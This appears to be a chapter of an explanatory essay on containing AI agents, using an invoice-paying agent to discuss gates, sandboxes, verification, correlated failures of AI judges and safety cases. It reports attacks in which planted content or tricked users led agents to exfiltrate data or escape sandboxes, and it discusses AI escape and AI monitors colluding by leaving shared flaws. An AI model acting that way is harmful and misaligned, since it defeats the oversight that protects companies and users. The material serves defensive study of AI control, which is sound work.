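For the invoice agent, a suitable language could have two kinds of line, one that pays an invoice and one that pays it if a condition holds. The gate reads the amounts and delivery records from the company's files before the program starts, and these values stay fixed while it runs. The program runs each line once, from top to bottom. Because it can't repeat a line or jump back, it always finishes, and it can't search through all the even numbers.

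Suppose the agent may spend €10,000 a day, has spent nothing yet and submits this program:

1. Pay invoice 101 (€4,000).
2. If order 102 has arrived, pay invoice 102 (€5,000).
3. If order 102 has not arrived, pay invoice 103 (€3,000).

A simple checker adds up all the amounts, gets €12,000 and refuses the program. This checker never approves a program that breaks the limit, but it also refuses some safe ones. This program is safe because lines 2 and 3 cannot both lead to a payment. A better checker adds up the two possible cases separately, gets €9,000 and €7,000, and approves the program.

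The better checker has more work to do because each additional independent condition doubles the number of cases. With 20 conditions there are about a million, which is manageable, but with 60 there are more than 10¹⁸. The company could limit the number of conditions or stop the checker after a second, but either choice means refusing some safe programs. With enough time, the checker could avoid those refusals in this language, but in a language that can express any computation, some are unavoidable because a gate that approves nothing unsafe must refuse any program it cannot settle.

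The number of safe programs the gate refuses depends on the checker. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on small models of programs, accepting a model only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. The rule refused 28.1 per cent of the safe models with three states and 52.7 per cent of those with five. More careful methods were tried on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. They determined whether a program would perform the forbidden action in 98.2 per cent of cases, and made no mistakes.

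If the checker refuses a program, the agent can often rewrite it and continue. The payment language cannot express "check the warehouse every hour until the paper arrives, then pay", but the agent can submit an ordinary payment request once the delivery is on record. A coding agent can do this less often, because many of the programs people want from it, such as a server that waits for requests, need loops with no fixed limit.

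## How do the methods combine, and how much risk is left?

A gate can hold back a payment until the warehouse has recorded the delivery, but this only helps if the agent has no other way to pay. The gate cannot ensure that by itself, whereas a sandbox can. The other methods also depend on one another, and another method can support or test most of the assumptions in this table:

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions, with what supports them | Remaining failure |
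|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent reaches only the permitted files, tools and services | The shared software has no exploitable flaw, and the settings are right (audits test both) | Harm through a permitted service |
| Action gate | Every action it allows obeys the policy | No action bypasses the gate (sandbox), and its code follows the policy (proof) | The policy allows something harmful |
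| Canonicalisation | Equivalent requests get the same decision | The rules for the standard form are right (audits), and the tool executes the form that the gate judged (gate) | A variant that the rules don't cover |
| Grounding | Each value in an action comes from a source entitled to supply it | The first labels are right (audits), and the agent can't change them (sandbox) | A false entry in a trusted record |
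| Formal verification | The gate's code meets its specification for every request | The specification matches what the company wants (human review), and the system underneath works (audits) | A harm that nobody specified |
| Audit | A known chance of finding a breach | The records are complete (gate), and the agent can't edit them (sandbox) | A rare breach, or a finding that comes too late |

Some of these dependencies are circular. An audit relies on the gate's log, the gate relies on the supplier list, and only an audit can find a mistake in the list. This would be a serious problem if the company had only its own records, but it can also check the bank's statement or phone the supplier. Everything ultimately depends on such outside evidence, the hardware and a few employees.

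Sometimes we can state exactly what one method leaves for another to cover. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) does this for skills, which are packages that give an agent new abilities. A skill declares the capabilities it needs, and the methods aim to prove that it never requests any others. Each method covers only part of a skill, and a theorem identifies the part that a gate still has to check while the skill runs.

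### One payment from start to finish

Suppose Norwell Paper emails invoice INV-0042 for €9,500 against purchase order 7781. The paper has arrived, and nobody has paid for it yet. If the company uses all the methods, the payment goes through these stages:

1. *Isolation.* The agent's tools run in a freshly started virtual machine that holds only Norwell's records and connects only to the gate. This would stop the agent from opening the payroll files, reading a competitor's prices or using an employee's browser.
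2. *Planning and reading.* As in CaMeL, a planner that never sees the email writes the steps, and a reader without tools extracts the invoice number and the amount. Both values carry a label that marks them as untrusted. An instruction hidden in the invoice could not add a second payment to the plan.
3. *Canonicalisation.* Software looks up Norwell's account and writes the request in the standard form. Another copy of the invoice, numbered "inv 42", would get the same form, so the agent could not pass it off as new. The fixed order of the fields also removes a place to hide information.
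4. *Decision.* The gate checks that the account comes from the supplier list, the order is open and for the same amount, the warehouse has recorded the delivery, and the day's total stays within €10,000. This would stop a payment to a fraudster or a bill for paper that never came. A proof shows that the gate's code applies these rules to every request.
5. *Execution.* The gate reserves the money and closes the order. A program outside the sandbox then adds the bank password to the approved form and sends it. The agent could not alter the request after the check or spend the same budget twice.
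6. *Confirmation.* The agent tells Norwell about the payment in a letter from an approved template, and software compares the date and amount with the bank's record. This would stop a letter about a payment that never happened.
7. *Audit.* An employee compares the gate's log with the bank statement, and a sample of the delivery records with the goods on the shelves. This comes too late to stop the payment, but it can reveal a mistake that will otherwise happen again.

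If a clerk ticks off the wrong delivery, the payment will pass the first six stages, and only the audit might find the error.

### The same payment without the sandbox

Suppose the company skips the first stage and runs the agent on an employee's computer. The agent finds a browser still logged in to the bank and sends €9,500 to a fraudster. The proof about the gate's code is still valid, but no request reached the gate, so the rule about accounts, the daily limit and the completeness of the log all fail together. The comparison with the bank statement will reveal the payment, perhaps weeks later.

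Leaving out the labels would matter much less here. The agent might copy an account number from a forged invoice into its request, but the gate would block the request because the account isn't on the supplier list. The labels and the list both protect against this fraud, whereas all the gate's rules depend on the sandbox.

This difference affects how to calculate the risk. If a guarantee needs several assumptions to hold, their chances of failure roughly add up. With three assumptions that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 3 per cent. If a fraudster has to get past several barriers, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one, provided that the barriers fail independently.

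*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes a missing boundary of this kind at Google. In tests in May 2026, an unintended internet connection let the company's Gemini model get into the systems of three real organisations. Google said that the model stopped each time, but by then it already had access. Raftari concludes that testers must keep verifying the boundary while the agent is running.

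### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a set of rules misses 10 per cent of attempted frauds, an AI reviewer also misses 10 per cent, and an employee misses 20 per cent. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this calculation because "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The calculated risk can look extremely small. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a single safety technique fails 1 per cent of the time, but the chance that several all fail together is only one in ten billion. Five techniques that fail independently would give that figure, since 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

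Now suppose that 5 per cent of attempts defeat all three layers through a shared weakness, such as a false entry in a list that they all consult. If the layers miss the remaining attempts at their usual rates, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0519, or about 5.2 per cent.

That is 26 times as much as before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. Making every layer twice as good would reduce the total only to about 5.0 per cent, while halving the shared weakness would reduce it to 2.7 per cent.

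To estimate the expected loss from these figures, the company also needs the number of attempts and the most that each could cost. With 100 attempts a year and a limit of €10,000 on each, the expected loss is at most €2,000 a year if the layers are independent, and about €52,000 with the shared weakness.

Attackers can also try repeatedly and learn from their attempts. Even if the layers are independent, a fraudster who makes 350 separate attempts, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of success, has about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.998³⁵⁰). A fraudster who discovers the shared weakness can use it every time, so the figure of 5.2 per cent no longer applies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends independent, overlapping layers but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because they are aimed at preventing accidents.

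Layers also have a cost in refused payments. If each of the three wrongly refuses 2 per cent of genuine payments, and they make these mistakes independently, together they refuse

1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588, or about 5.9 per cent.

A company that makes 200 payments a day would have about 12 genuine ones held up daily for somebody to review.

### Where shared weaknesses come from

Layers often share more than their designers intended. They may read the same records, run on the same kernel or be managed by the same administrator. Raftari points out that OpenAI's package store supplied software to the agents, gave them a target to attack and served as their shared memory. Separate reviews can find each control acceptable and still miss a way around them that an agent can create by combining its tools.

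AI models can also share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If all these models have a common origin, one may introduce a flaw that another overlooks and a third never tests for. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Checks that share no other weakness can still fail together when a case is hard. For example, a forged invoice that copies a real one in every detail may fool both an AI reviewer and an employee.

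A company can first list the trusted base of each layer and look for anything that appears in more than one. It can then corrupt a test copy of each shared component, for example by putting a false account in the supplier list, and check which layers detect the change. It should also run the same test attempts through each layer separately and count how many no layer catches.

A fairly small number of tests can expose a large shared weakness. If 5.2 per cent of attempts get past all the layers, the chance that 100 representative tests reveal no such failure is only about 0.5 per cent. Confirming that the layers are as good as the multiplication suggests takes many more tests. The company would need about 1,500 tests without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.2 per cent.

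For very low rates, testing becomes hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the multiplication argument "simplistic" because there is no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent, although tests can reveal that they are not. They give an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman of two systems that each fail once in a million uses:

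- One has 100 faults, and each causes a failure once in 100 million uses.
- The other has 100,000 faults, and each causes a failure once in 100 billion uses.

After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all the faults in the system with 100 faults, but only about 1 per cent of those in the other system, so fixing the faults they found would hardly improve that second system.

### Rules and AI judges in the same gate

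*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured shared failures in gates for agents' actions. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were four AI judges from two companies.

| Pair of layers | Missed separately | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
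|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Of the 59 dangerous actions that one of these judges missed, the other also missed 29, while the rules missed only 7. Reliability engineers use a similar ratio, the beta factor, for the chance that whatever disables one safety channel also disables the others.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

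n = ln P / ln g

where P is the share of dangerous actions that all the layers miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds only about a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge together count as about 2.1 layers. Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly.

The four judges together missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, counting any action passed to a human as a miss. Adding the rules reduced this to two. But making a layer more accurate does not always improve the combination. A set of extra rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the dangerous actions that a group of three judges had missed.

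The results favour combining different kinds of layer, but they don't prove that rules and judges fail independently, because the sample was too small and nobody adapted the actions to get past the gate. The rules were also much weaker outside the areas they were written for, missing 52.9 per cent of dangerous actions in a separate collection that dealt largely with cloud systems.

In Yang's evaluation, one judge missed 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions if referring an action to a human counted as catching it, and 9.8 per cent if it didn't. Which figure is more realistic depends on how carefully the human checks those actions.

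### How Anthropic contains Claude

Experience at Anthropic suggests that people often don't check an AI agent's requests carefully. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users of its coding agent approved the vast majority of permission requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. In response, it added a sandbox where the agent can work without asking, which reduced requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use.

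The company chooses the form of isolation partly by what the user is able to judge:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the user does | What a misbehaving agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | In a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing | That container |
| Claude Code, for programmers | On the user's computer, in a process sandbox | Approves exceptions | The project folder |
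| Claude Cowork, for office work | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | Chooses which folders to share | The shared folders |

Asking the user to approve a command makes some sense when the user is a programmer, who can usually tell what it will do. Cowork has a fixed boundary instead because most office workers can't tell.

Failures have still occurred. In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the model sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Defences that look for instructions that conflict with the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

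In Cowork, a malicious file caused the agent to send a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, but it allowed the transfer because the product has to contact Anthropic to work, so Anthropic's address was on the allowlist. The repaired version checks where a request comes from as well as where it is going, and allows it only if it carries the virtual machine's own credentials.

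Outsiders also reported three flaws that let code in a project run before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust that project. Isolation interfered with monitoring because the security software on customers' computers could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

In May 2026, Anthropic said that its standard components had held and that most of the trouble came from its own additions. It concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". But in August, the agent that Trail of Bits tested broke out of standard virtual machine software, so a component's good record against earlier attackers may not last.

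Claude Code's auto mode checks commands in place of the user. It blocks only about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands but misses about 17 per cent of actions that go beyond the agent's task. Anthropic therefore recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

### Advice from the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, gives similar advice in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (3 June 2026). The brief distinguishes deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and fixed permissions, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that look for attacks. It recommends placing firm limits outside the agent's reasoning, where planted text cannot override them. Classifiers can then reduce the number of successful attacks without restricting the agent so much that it becomes useless.

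The brief also uses Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". An agent is especially dangerous if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. The invoice agent does all three. The company could divide the work so that each part lacks at least one of these abilities. For example, the component that reads emails could be barred from seeing other private data and from sending anything. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such restrictions make an agent less useful.

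The brief warns that people who click through approval requests may create an "illusion of oversight". It divides responsibility for security among developers, companies that deploy agents, tool providers and users. This is sensible, but nobody may end up examining the whole combination. The brief gives no figures for how much protection each layer adds.

### From layers to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Developers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already have to produce one, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, which puts the burden of proof on them rather than on the regulator. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose six steps for AI, which would look like this for the invoice agent:

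1. Define the system and its setting, including the model, gate, sandbox, bank connection and staff.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes, such as paying out more than €10,000 in a day.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't edit the supplier list.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts.
5. Estimate the chance that each part causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
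6. Estimate the chance that several parts cause one together.

Suppose the company wants to show that the chance of breaking the daily limit in the coming year is below 1 per cent. It estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that the gate fails to enforce the limit and a 0.2 per cent chance that somebody changes the limit without permission. A payment could also bypass the gate, but only if the agent escaped from the sandbox and then found another way into the bank account. The company puts each of these at 5 per cent and multiplies them to get 0.25 per cent. It adds another 0.25 per cent for shared causes, such as an administrator who misconfigures both barriers, which brings its estimate for a bypass to 0.5 per cent.

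The total risk is at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8 per cent, which meets the target. Adding the three figures is safe even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The 0.5 per cent is the weakest figure because it depends on how independent the two barriers are. The allowance for shared causes is largely a judgement, and if it were 1 per cent instead of 0.25, the total would exceed the target.

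*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments that safety cases use. This example uses two of those types, one that tries to show by deduction that layered controls together meet the safety criteria and another that relies on containing the system.

Whoever writes a safety case may overlook a danger, and a reviewer who reads only that case may miss it too. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the regulator can weigh the two as in a trial. They also recommend that auditors keep checking the safety case while the system is in use and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case.

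Clymer and colleagues rate isolation as strong in practicality and in the confidence it can provide, but weak in scalability, meaning how far the argument extends to very capable and useful systems. (A subheading in the same passage says "moderate".) They give the low rating because most cognitive work requires contact with the world, so an isolated AI could not automate half of it. The rating therefore reflects an isolated AI's limited usefulness and doesn't imply that a capable one would necessarily get out.

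Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to justify confidence in a system that contains AI. In the *trustworthiness* approach, engineers try to establish that the AI itself behaves well, through training, testing and internal safeguards. In the *dependability* approach, they trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which they can check thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second but see a spectrum between the two.

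One model for combining containment methods is a nuclear power station. An operating system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes when conditions move towards the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if they go beyond it. The safety argument relies only on the shutdown system. The other two make shutdowns rare, because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

The invoice agent can use the same arrangement. Training and an AI reviewer reduce the number of bad requests, while the verified gate enforces the limit even if they fail, so the company can justify the limit without multiplying doubtful probabilities. This works only for rules that a simple gate can check. Checking whether a letter is honest requires AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI guards can provide only weak assurance. They also want guards to be outside the main model, because an internal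 safeguard relies on the model's own picture of the world and repeats its mistakes.

### Does containment keep pace with capability?

Some researchers see containment as a lasting foundation for AI safety, and others see it as a stopgap. Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem supports the first view because it holds no matter how capable the model is.

The theorem's assumptions may also not hold. Moon and Varshney recommend putting a sandbox beneath the verified layer to contain faults that the proof doesn't cover, but they mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. More capable agents are likely to find such flaws sooner.

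In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith argues for treating containment as a stopgap. Advanced AIs might use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise as they happen. Checking every action may be too expensive, and a check may come too late. The AI may also work against the people checking it, who can't see how it thinks. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction about a confined superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out".

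Carlsmith thinks containment looks most promising for AIs that are below superintelligence but still capable enough to help with safety research. Even partial barriers to a superintelligence could matter, because an AI deciding whether to rebel would consider its chance of success. But Carlsmith expects that by the time people build full superintelligences, they will probably also need a mature science of controlling what AIs want.

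Bloomfield and Rushby prefer external guards, but they fear that guards and monitors may prove inadequate for failures involving more advanced AI, especially those that arise from its wider effects on society. For example, a guard around a single agent would not detect a gradual loss of jobs or of trust in institutions.

Companies also keep giving agents more to do. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing. If the chance of a serious failure halves while the damage it could cause triples, the expected harm rises by half. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great.

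The argument that containment can provide a lasting foundation is therefore convincing for jobs that stay narrow. If the invoice agent still has only a few permitted actions in ten years, a much more intelligent model could run it under the same limits, as long as the sandbox keeps improving. An agent that designs new software or conducts research is harder to contain, because its useful output is too varied for a short policy to cover and too complex for people to check quickly. Containment of such agents will probably weaken as they become more capable, unless the tools for checking their output improve at least as fast.

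AI could help build those tools, and it already writes proofs that a small checker can verify. Carlsmith thinks containing a superintelligence would require superhuman help, which people might get by working up from weaker systems they have reason to trust. Relying on untrusted AIs for this would be "extremely dicey", because they might cooperate with the system they are supposed to contain. Such an AI could deliberately leave the same flaw in several layers, and tests for accidental failures would be unlikely to find it.
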